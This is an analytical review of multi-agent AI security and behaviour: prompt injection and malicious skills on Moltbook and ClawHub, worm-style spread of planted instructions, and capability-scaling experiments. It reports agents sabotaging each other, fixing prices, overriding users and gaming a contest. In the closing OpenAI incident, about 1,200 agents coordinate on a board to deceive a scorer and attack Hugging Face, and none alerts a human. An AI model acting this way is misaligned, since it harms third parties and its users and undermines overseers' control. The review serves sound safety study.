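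The claim still conflates how often an agent encounters malicious instructions with how often it obeys them. The first depends on the design of the site and the scaffold, while the second depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which can change with every release.

### The exposed database

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security firm's researchers got into Moltbook's database using a key they found in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Publishing such a key is safe if the database has rules about what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so the key gave access to everything in it.

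The database held 1.5 million access tokens, and anyone with a token could post as the agent it belonged to. It also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. Visitors could also change the data, which Wiz proved by editing a live post. On a forum for agents, this is worse than a leak because an attacker could have put instructions into popular posts that thousands of agents would read.

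Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next day. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the fault independently, so attackers may have found it too. Wiz traced it to a single configuration setting on a site whose founder had let an AI write all the code. The fault is evidence about hastily built websites and would have been just as serious on a forum for people.

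### Malicious skills

Skills, the add-on instructions that operators install, were a more lasting problem. OpenClaw users get many of them from a marketplace called ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there required only a file and an account more than a week old. On 1 February the firm Koi Security disclosed a campaign of malicious skills, and by 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 of them to twelve accounts.

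*ASTELD* (2026), which uses OpenClaw as a case study, gives the results of two early scans. The largest audit came later, in *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, after Koi | More than 10,700 | More than 824 | About 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

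The falling share doesn't prove that ClawHub became safer, because the auditors used different methods and the marketplace grew more than twentyfold. A burst of activity by a few publishers would produce the same pattern. Two accounts had published 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. *ASTELD* links one of them to the February campaign, so some of that account's skills may have stayed available for weeks after the disclosure. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry.

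Other counts are not comparable with these. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but counted copies separately and did not review every skill its scanner flagged. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and a careless author can create one without meaning harm.

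Many of the February skills hardly needed an agent. They used a fake error message to get the user to paste in a command that installed password-stealing software. Others instructed the agent to find credentials and send them elsewhere.

Skills of the second kind are harder to detect because the harm can be split between plain language and code. Zhao and colleagues describe a presentation-editing skill whose written instructions require a backup and whose code sends a file to an outside server. The backup looks routine, and many legitimate programs send files to outside servers, but together the instructions and code copy the user's presentation to a stranger. OpenClaw later adopted VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but *ASTELD* argues that conventional code scanners can't catch attacks written entirely in ordinary language.

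Zhao and colleagues built a scanner that examines both parts. About 80% of its alarms were correct on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. On ClawHub, they could confirm only 627 of 2,473 alarms, or 25%, probably because malicious skills are much rarer there. A marketplace that relied on such a scanner would still need people to check the results.

### How many posts carried hidden instructions?

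Published estimates of harmful content on Moltbook range from less than 1% to almost 20% of posts, mostly because they measure different things. The first count came from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026). *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) used data from the same monitoring project to study how agents share instructions.

| Source | Posts | What counted | Share |
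|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 (28–31 January) | Embedded instructions meant to manipulate AI readers | 2.6% |
| *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* | 2,615,098 (27 January to 14 April) | A match with any of 11 text patterns | 0.35% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 (28 January to 13 February) | Malicious: scams, credential theft, malware, destructive commands | 1.48% |
| *When Agents Talk* | The same posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.28% |
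| Manik and Wang | 39,026 | At least one cue from a list that includes "use", "run" and "should" | 18.4% |

The last two percentages measure almost entirely different things, so neither confirms the other. Manik and Wang would count a post advising agents to rest. The 18.28% comes from *When Agents Talk*, for which the company 10a Labs used a language model to sort the posts. Most of the posts behind that figure are in the "manipulative" class, which includes flattery, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. The company checked about 400 posts by hand, found that most disagreements with the model's labels were in that class, and warns that the class may include too much. The 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, is the better estimate of attacks, because a security expert reviewed posts that the model had flagged as malicious.

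Even the posts classed as malicious are not all technical attacks. *No Agent's Land*, which reprints the 10a Labs report with commentary, includes a full breakdown in which the second-largest group of malicious posts is 181 predictions that civilisation will collapse.

The pattern-matching count can miss an injection in unusual wording, and it can also flag a harmless post that explains how to send a command to Moltbook. Its makers have not formally tested its accuracy. If it used roughly the same definition as the first count, the share of posts containing injections fell by 87%, but the daily number of injections fell only from about 169 to 119. Most of the decline in the share would then come from a large increase in other posts.

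The widely repeated claim that one actor wrote most of the injections (e.g. Tran, 2026, *Lessons from Moltbook*) rests on tiny counts. Riegler and Gautam found that one account had written 17 of 28 comments containing commands and 18 of 21 comments matching patterns of manipulation. Those 49 matches are separate from the 506 posts with injections, and the account had written only four posts of any kind. The longer archive contains 9,247 flagged posts from 1,746 agents, about 1% of the agents that posted.

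A single operator could still produce a great many injection posts. 10a Labs found that two accounts, probably run by the same person, published 1,884 of them in under four hours on 31 January. That is nearly four times as many as Riegler and Gautam counted in their whole sample, so estimates from those days depend heavily on how many of these posts a researcher happened to collect. Two accounts also wrote all 207 posts in the largest group, a trading scam. Other attacks were more spread out, with 85 accounts writing the 100 posts in a group about stealing access keys.

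### Did agents obey, or warn one another?

Manik and Wang also examined 5,712 comments and found that replies with phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" were more common under posts containing instruction words than under other posts. They interpret this as agents enforcing norms without human oversight.

The evidence for that is weak. A post about computer security is likely to contain "must" or "run", and a reply on the same subject is likely to contain "risky", whether or not anyone is issuing a warning. Comparing posts on the same topic would help separate actual warnings from the effect of a shared subject. Agents did discuss the danger. Security incidents and malicious skills were the third most common theme among the busiest posts that 10a Labs analysed. But a warning in the comments protects only agents that read it before they act.

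These counts don't show whether agents obeyed. The best evidence on this comes from a field test described in Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The security firm used only the site's normal features to publish content that led agents to send a harmless signal to its server. In under a week, it received signals from more than 1,000 distinct endpoints in over 70 countries.

This shows that many agents would act on a stranger's post. It doesn't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many agents read the posts. Some agents that agreed to a harmless request might have refused a harmful one.

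### When does an instruction spread?

An injection becomes a problem for the whole network if the agents that obey it also pass it on. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, *R*, the average number of others that each case infects. A simple version for agents is:

$$R = c \times p \times d$$

Here *c* is the number of contacts per day, or agents that read something the affected agent has written, *p* is the chance that a contact passes on the instruction, and *d* is the number of days the instruction stays active, for example in the agent's memory. If *R* is below 1, each round of new cases is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. If *R* is above 1, the spread grows until few unaffected agents are left.

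Suppose, using invented figures, that an affected agent reaches 20 others a day, each contact has a 0.5% chance of passing on the instruction, and the instruction lasts five days. Then *R* = 20 × 0.005 × 5 = 0.5. A hundred affected agents would pass the instruction to 50 more, those to 25, and so on, for a total of about 200.

Now suppose that developers make agents more resistant, so that only 0.2% of contacts succeed, but each agent reaches 200 others a day. *R* is then 200 × 0.002 × 5 = 2. New cases would double each round, so the same hundred agents would lead to about 100,000 new cases in the tenth round. The network is more fragile even though each agent is two and a half times harder to hijack, because each agent makes ten times as many contacts.

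Developers would have to reduce the success rate to below 0.1% to bring *R* below 1 through resistance alone. Clearing the instruction from memory after one day would lower *R* to 0.4 without any change to the model.

The formula unrealistically assumes that agents are alike and that *p* is fixed. A few widely read agents can account for most of the spread. An attacker can also keep rewording an instruction until it works, and if every agent runs on the same model, the successful wording may work on nearly all of them.

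*AgentWorm* (2026) applied a similar model to attacks on several language models. It assumed that each affected agent contacts five others per round and used measured success rates of 40% for the most resistant language model and 84% for a compliant one. At those rates, each affected agent would affect 2.0 or 4.2 others in a single round. The same equations predict a lasting outbreak for both language models even if operators clean half of the affected agents each round.

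### Are newer models harder to hijack?

No published study appears to have run the same attacks on models from January 2026 and from the end of that year. The nearest evidence is *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which tested four models in September. Each simulated person had an OpenClaw assistant with its own memory. The assistants could not contact one another and only read and wrote files that their users exchanged. The researchers planted an instruction in one file and followed it through 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people.

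| Model | Released | Clean assistants that adopted the goal after reading an affected file | Assistants affected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2025 | 94% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 76% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 69% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 100% | 98% |

The newer of the two OpenAI models did much better than the older one. But the worst result also came from a 2026 model, so a later release date does not guarantee resistance. The scaffold and tasks were the same throughout, so the difference between 38% and 98% comes from the models and the attacks tuned for each of them. This is evidence against the view that the weakness lies only in the design around the model.

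The attackers needed 4,002 trial runs to find an instruction that spread reliably among assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, though the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna had been doing about as badly at a comparable stage. The researchers conclude that stronger models will probably make attacks more expensive without ruling them out. The added expense is good protection against a hobbyist, but much weaker against a criminal group that can reuse one successful attack on millions of agents.

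The simulations also support the emphasis on contacts. In the larger groups, which had 30 assistants, each one affected early passed the instruction to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. That number fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. An assistant that read an affected file usually adopted the instruction, so the main limit on spread was how rarely unaffected assistants came across such files. Even with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60–80% of the larger groups.

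### What should persist

The most basic weakness is that a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text in the same input. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) explains that models often have no reliable way to tell the two apart. The table separates weaknesses of this kind from those specific to Moltbook.

| Weakness | Likely to persist in later networks? |
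|---|---|
| Instructions and untrusted text share one input | Yes, until developers find a dependable way to separate them |
| Extensions written by strangers | Yes, though marketplaces can check publishers and remove bad skills faster |
| Broad permissions and lasting memory | Yes, because they are much of what makes an agent useful |
| One instruction file that every agent fetches and follows | Partly. A company also needs to update its agents centrally, but will probably guard the file better |
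| An unprotected database | No. Moltbook fixed it within hours |
| Almost unlimited posting, up to 4,999 posts in one minute | Mostly no. Limits on posting are standard elsewhere |

These failures are likely to persist, but defenses can reduce the danger. OpenClaw saves new memories without screening them and lets agents contact almost any public website by default. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an ordinary classifier that checked memories before the assistant saved them caught every memory affected by the main attack, but it also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Restricting agents to a list of approved websites would have blocked the main version of the attack. But convenience discourages people from using such measures, just as it led to the unsafe defaults that let the Morris worm spread.

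Much of this evidence concerns the risks of running even a single agent, rather than multi-agent risk. A malicious skill or an exposed database can let someone steal from an agent's owner even if that agent never interacts with another. Only the spread of instructions between agents clearly depends on interaction, and the evidence for it comes mainly from simulations, since none of the Moltbook counts traced an instruction from one agent to the next. A company planning a large network could estimate this danger before launch if it knew how many agents read each message, how often a determined attacker can manipulate its model, and how long a bad instruction stays in memory.

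## Does group behaviour change as agents become more capable?

The most direct way to find out whether a result from weak agents applies to strong ones is to give both the same group task. How well the weaker agents predict the stronger ones depends on how the behaviour changes with capability. If it grows steadily, results from a few models of different strength give a rough forecast for the next one. If it appears only above some level of capability, tests on weaker models won't reveal it. A behaviour can also reverse. For example, agents might get better at sabotaging one another until they can foresee retaliation, and then mostly stop, so a forecast based on agents of middling capability would wrongly predict more sabotage.

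An experiment needs to test agents at three or more levels of capability to tell these patterns apart, and many test only two. Developers also change the training data and safety training between releases, so models differ in more than capability. If a newer model behaves better in a group, the reason may be that it is more capable or that its developer trained it to be more considerate.

In August 2026, Anthropic published such comparisons across its Claude models. The oldest were Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the newer models included Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Sonnet models are generally less capable than Opus models, and Mythos models are the most capable.

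### Hunting for flaws and building a game

In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual machine, and all were given the same prompt. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

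The group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and the group on Opus 4.8 found 41. Independent agents found 21 on Mythos Preview and 14 on Opus 4.8. The stronger model's lead was much larger in groups, but this is only weak evidence that capable agents gain more from working together, because the runs were unequal. The Mythos Preview group used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model produces), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group also found about half of its flaws outside the directories where the independent agents had to look. Inside those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

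Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common. The group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, but the independent agents, which found 21 in all, added only nine to the group's 266. More interestingly, the agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw, although they had all started with the same instructions.

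Building software together is harder than searching for flaws, where an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to make a text-based fantasy game, and tracked their pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared version. The 80-agent groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

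Groups on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only groups on Sonnet 5 merged a high share while also doing a fair amount of work on files other agents had written. Someone tracking only merged proposals would have seen steady progress in cooperation and missed that agents on two of the newer models were mostly avoiding each other's work. Sonnet 5 had the best result despite belonging to a less capable line than Mythos Preview, which suggests that something in its training mattered more than its general ability.

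None of this produced a good game. The games didn't run at human speed, and players could hardly understand the controls. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one chief executive, made little difference.

### Pooling what each agent knows

A second set of experiments tested whether agents can use information that others hold. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the better one. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it used.

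Anthropic describes this as performance that scales with the model's intelligence. The jump from 36% to 85% looks more like a threshold, but it may be neither, because a moderate improvement in each agent could look like a sudden change in the group. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group chooses correctly only if each of its four members mentions a fact that no other member has. If each does so 70% of the time, independently of the others, the group succeeds 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. If each does so 96% of the time, the group succeeds 85% of the time. Researchers could check this by counting how often agents mention their private facts, as well as how often the group gets the answer right.

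The companion experiment tested whether agents notice when an informant lies to them. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that any informant might be unreliable. Newer models did better. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The informants were scripts, so the experiment tested how one agent judges what it is told, not how a group of agents behaves.

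An agent that trusted nobody would catch the liar in one task, but in the other it would ignore a colleague who had the one fact that mattered. Mythos 5 did best at both, so greater suspicion alone can't explain its advantage. It seems to be better at deciding whom to believe, which would make a group of such agents harder to mislead and better at carrying out a plan, regardless of whose interests the plan served.

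### Prices and identical choices

In the price-setting experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a market. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no way to talk still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list.

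Anthropic counts both the agreement on minimum prices and the price matching as collusion. The agreement clearly is, but matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs also end up charging the same price in textbook competition, close to cost. A price that stays well above the wholesale price would show collusion.

The published results don't report each model separately, so they show that recent Claude models will fix prices but not whether stronger ones do it more. They therefore can't test Hammond and colleagues' prediction that collusion could get worse as agents become more capable.

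Other experiments produced failures because the agents were too alike. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

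A more capable model wouldn't obviously stop its copies from all having the same idea. Two copies of a strong model, given the same situation, have as much in common as two copies of a weak one. A strong model might foresee the problem and choose at random, but only if it thinks about the other agents before acting. Anthropic points out that agents in a real network would be more varied than these were, because they would have different operators, memories and models.

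### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The experiment with the clearest differences between models is also the most alarming. Researchers told three copies of the same model to each rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the test 120 times for each model.

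The agents got into fights regardless of which model they ran on. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the server and disguised what they were doing. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent won by force or the fight was still going when time ran out, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, agents apologised, removed their own malicious code and asked a human to step in.

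This is the best example so far of a behaviour that reverses, but the reversal is in how conflicts end. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent had already won by force before it backed down and the three agents made peace. A late truce is fine if everyone can undo the damage, but it would be much less reassuring if the agents had been fighting over a payment system. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

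Truces also did not consistently become more common as models became more capable. Sonnet 5 ranked second for truces, behind Mythos 5 but ahead of the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that the willingness to get along with others is separate from other abilities. The results fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because they cover at most six models that differ from one another in several ways.

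A truce also isn't always what the users wanted. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. After losing, the other two gave up the jobs their users had assigned. The result was peaceful, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to people. Sellers also need to reach and keep agreements in order to fix prices, so making agents better at resolving conflicts may make price fixing worse.

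### When everyone has their own agent

Everyday conflicts usually leave some room for compromise, which the instructions in the turf war did not. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. It compared giving each person a separate agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve everyone. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

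Teams whose agents could talk to each other usually still did worse than the coordinator. The table gives results for two Claude models, and Opus 5 is the stronger one. For the budget and the code queue, the figures are percentages of the best achievable result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

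| Setting | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 12 | 32 | 30 | 64 |
| Programmers sharing a queue for merging code | 78 | 93 | 81 | 92 |
| Clinic, facts scattered over several calls | 44.8 | 59.6 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 85.2 | 88.7 | 71.1 | 83.3 |

The stronger model's team did better in three of the four rows, but the disadvantage of having separate agents didn't consistently shrink. The gap between team and coordinator narrowed from 15 to 11 points in the code queue and barely changed in the clinic with scattered facts. It grew from 20 to 34 points in the budget task, although the Opus 5 team achieved 47% of what its coordinator did, up from 38%.

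The last row shows the opposite result. When callers gave all their facts at once, the weaker model's team beat the stronger model's by 14 points. Opus 5's agents looked further ahead in the calendar, and in three-quarters of the cases they missed, they booked the urgent patient on a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. This spared the routine patient but left the urgent one waiting past the deadline, so behaviour that seems considerate can produce a bad result for the group.

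Messaging one another didn't always help either. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents had an 81.0% success rate when they could not send messages, compared with 69.5% on the same episodes when they could. Without messages, they still had shared patient notes.

The budget task failed for a different reason. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose work came first. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size.

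Some kinds of bad behaviour varied more by developer than by model capability. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two episodes, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher, so a researcher who looked only at the score might have mistaken it for good coordination.

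In the group orders for food and travel, agents' capability made little difference to whether they respected other people's wishes. At least one agent overrode another user's request in 72% of episodes with Opus 5, 74% with Sonnet 5, and 65% and 77% with two OpenAI models. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58% of Opus 5 episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 episodes. A language model judged which claims were unsupported, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones, so the five-point difference is weak evidence that the two models differ.

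Few other comparisons exist. In the study of malicious instructions in shared files, the newer of two OpenAI models was less likely to pass the instructions on, but another new model was the most likely of all to do so. Paliskara and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, in which coordination lowered accuracy on step-by-step tasks across 260 configurations. The agents in those tests shared a goal, so conflicting loyalties can't explain the loss. Most of the evidence comparing weaker and stronger models in groups comes from Anthropic and its research fellows, and much of it covers only Claude.

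### What a longer time horizon changes

Groups can also fail because their members can't finish long tasks. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, from the nonprofit METR, in which a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are often several times faster than that on the tasks they complete.

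Shortly before Moltbook opened, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models' abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the horizon on METR's original plot doubles every four months. At that rate, a horizon of just under 5 hours would grow to about 27 hours in ten months.

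A simple model shows what such a change could mean for a long project. Assume that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, and call its chance of getting through one hour *s*. Its chance of getting through *t* hours is then *s* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *s*<sup>t</sup>. The time horizon *H* is the length at which this chance is one half, so *s*<sup>H</sup> = 1/2 and *s* = 2<sup>−1/H</sup>. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is therefore:

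$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

For an agent with a horizon of 4 hours, a 40-hour project is ten horizons long, so the agent must in effect win ten coin tosses. Its chance of finishing is 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.1%. With a horizon of 27 hours, the project is about one and a half horizons long, and the chance is about 36%.

| Length of project | Success if *H* = 4 hours | Success if *H* = 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
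| 4 hours | 50% | 90% |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 0.1% | 36% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | About 1 in a trillion | 1.6% |

The agent's hourly reliability rises only from 84% to 97.5%, but the share of week-long projects that succeed would rise from almost none to a third within a year. To an observer, steady progress in the agents would look like a sudden jump in project success. Month-long projects would still nearly always fail, so failures at that scale would remain uninformative.

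The constant failure rate is an assumption that METR doesn't make. It fits a logistic curve, in which success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, which is one plausible steepness for that curve, a 40-hour project would succeed 9% of the time at a 4-hour horizon and 40% at a 27-hour horizon. The choice of curve hardly affects the figure for the 27-hour horizon, but it changes the figure for the 4-hour horizon by a factor of about 90.

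Failure also depends more on the task than on chance in each hour of work. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some projects are therefore beyond a given model, even with repeated attempts.

The 27-hour figure is an extrapolation, and horizons that long are hard to measure. METR considered figures above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks, and has since added much longer tasks. The older set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. The uncertainty was already large early in the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence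 interval from 5.3 to 66.

Reanalyses support the trend more than the exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a measured horizon of 27 hours were wrong by that much, the chance of finishing a 40-hour project would be anywhere from 9% to 64%. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples don't always represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The increase from 4 hours to 27 is above the 2-to-30-minute range where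 difficulty barely changes.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success, while organising a strike or running a market has no such test. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at a success rate of 80%, horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are less than a thirtieth of what extrapolations of METR's results imply. The 36% is therefore probably too high for a messy project involving other agents and people.

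Working in a group can raise the chance of success again. Suppose agents with a 4-hour horizon divide a 40-hour project into ten 4-hour parts, and each attempt at a part succeeds half the time. If nobody checks the work, all ten parts succeed only 0.1% of the time. But if a second agent can recognise a failed part and have it redone, with up to five attempts at each part, each part succeeds about 97% of the time and the whole project 73%. This assumes that the project divides neatly, that each attempt is independent and that the checker is never wrong, none of which is likely. METR even chooses tasks that people can't easily split. Still, weak agents that check one another well could outperform much stronger agents working alone, so we can't use the best model's time horizon to predict when groups will be able to carry out a plan.

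### Which early failures were only a lack of ability?

We can learn almost nothing about what stronger agents will do from the abandoned projects on Moltbook. If agents with a 4-hour horizon attempted ten 40-hour projects, the constant-rate model gives a 99% chance that all ten would fail, however determined the agents were. For agents with a 27-hour horizon, that chance is about 1%. Ten failures on a forum of agents that strong would therefore suggest that they weren't trying, or that something other than their individual ability was stopping them.

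The early models' tangled code was also a temporary problem, since newer models merged most of the code they proposed. Most models' failure to pool scattered facts was probably temporary too. Only Mythos 5 did this well, but one success is enough to show that groups of agents can do it.

Other problems persisted even though the models were able to avoid them, and the clearest evidence comes from the clinic. When Opus 5's team missed a patient whose facts were scattered over several calls, the agent handling the case already had every relevant fact 57% of the time. Clearer instructions about booking raised the team's success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions. The model hadn't changed, so it must already have been capable of the better result. In the group orders, agents often placed an order before reading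 a message that had already arrived. Blocking the order until they had read their messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed episodes, compared with 46% when the episodes were simply rerun.

The same reasoning applies to the turf war, where even the models that later made peace began with sabotage, and to price-fixing, which takes some skill. Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that other parties have their own interests, but don't act on that knowledge unless prompted. It would not be sensible to wait for more capable models to solve such problems. Changes to instructions, tools and the rules of the shared space worked in several of these experiments, but someone has to be able to make them, and nobody is in charge of every place where agents now meet. In one safety test, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, according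 to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

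## Did stronger agents later behave as the early communities suggested?

Since people first argued about Moltbook in February 2026, several groups of stronger agents have organised themselves on a large scale, which allows a partial check on the early views. In August, the Cooperative AI Foundation analysed three multi-agent incidents. In the first, human hackers split a spying campaign into harmless-looking jobs for copies of Claude. This incident can't test the February views, because Anthropic disclosed it in November 2025, before Moltbook opened. In the second, a safety test, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across runs. In the third, which is the best documented and the most like a forum, a large group of OpenAI's agents set up a message board and used it to attack another company.

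### The message board inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May, when the company was training several research models. In many of the training tasks, the agents were not supposed to contact one another or use the internet. But they shared a service for downloading software, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking others for a missing file. Other agents began leaving messages too. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this messaging in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in July didn't know how significant the messaging was. When they rebuilt the service, they accidentally erased the agents' messages.

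OpenAI then restarted a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of the 198 left a request for help, and a new board formed around the request.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next five days from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they set out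 to deceive it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The board let agents build on one another's work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time left, and the newcomer handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents specialised, kept mailboxes, and began signing messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally impersonated another. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results alone. That is plausible, but nobody has checked by rerunning the test without a board.

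Messages also changed what some agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that attacking a real company's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission to continue. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have given many of them an excuse to cheat more than a motive.

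### Few agents objected, and none told a human

Some agents refused to take part, including two quoted by OpenAI that judged the activity unethical or wrong. OpenAI also reports that others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. OpenAI's account shows that a few agents tried to stop parts of the attack, but the Cooperative AI Foundation, publishing the same day, wrote that it had no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group.

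While the attack was growing, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined in. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one.

These counts are less certain than the main events. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

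The incident is also a poor guide to how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, because OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards in its products. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions.

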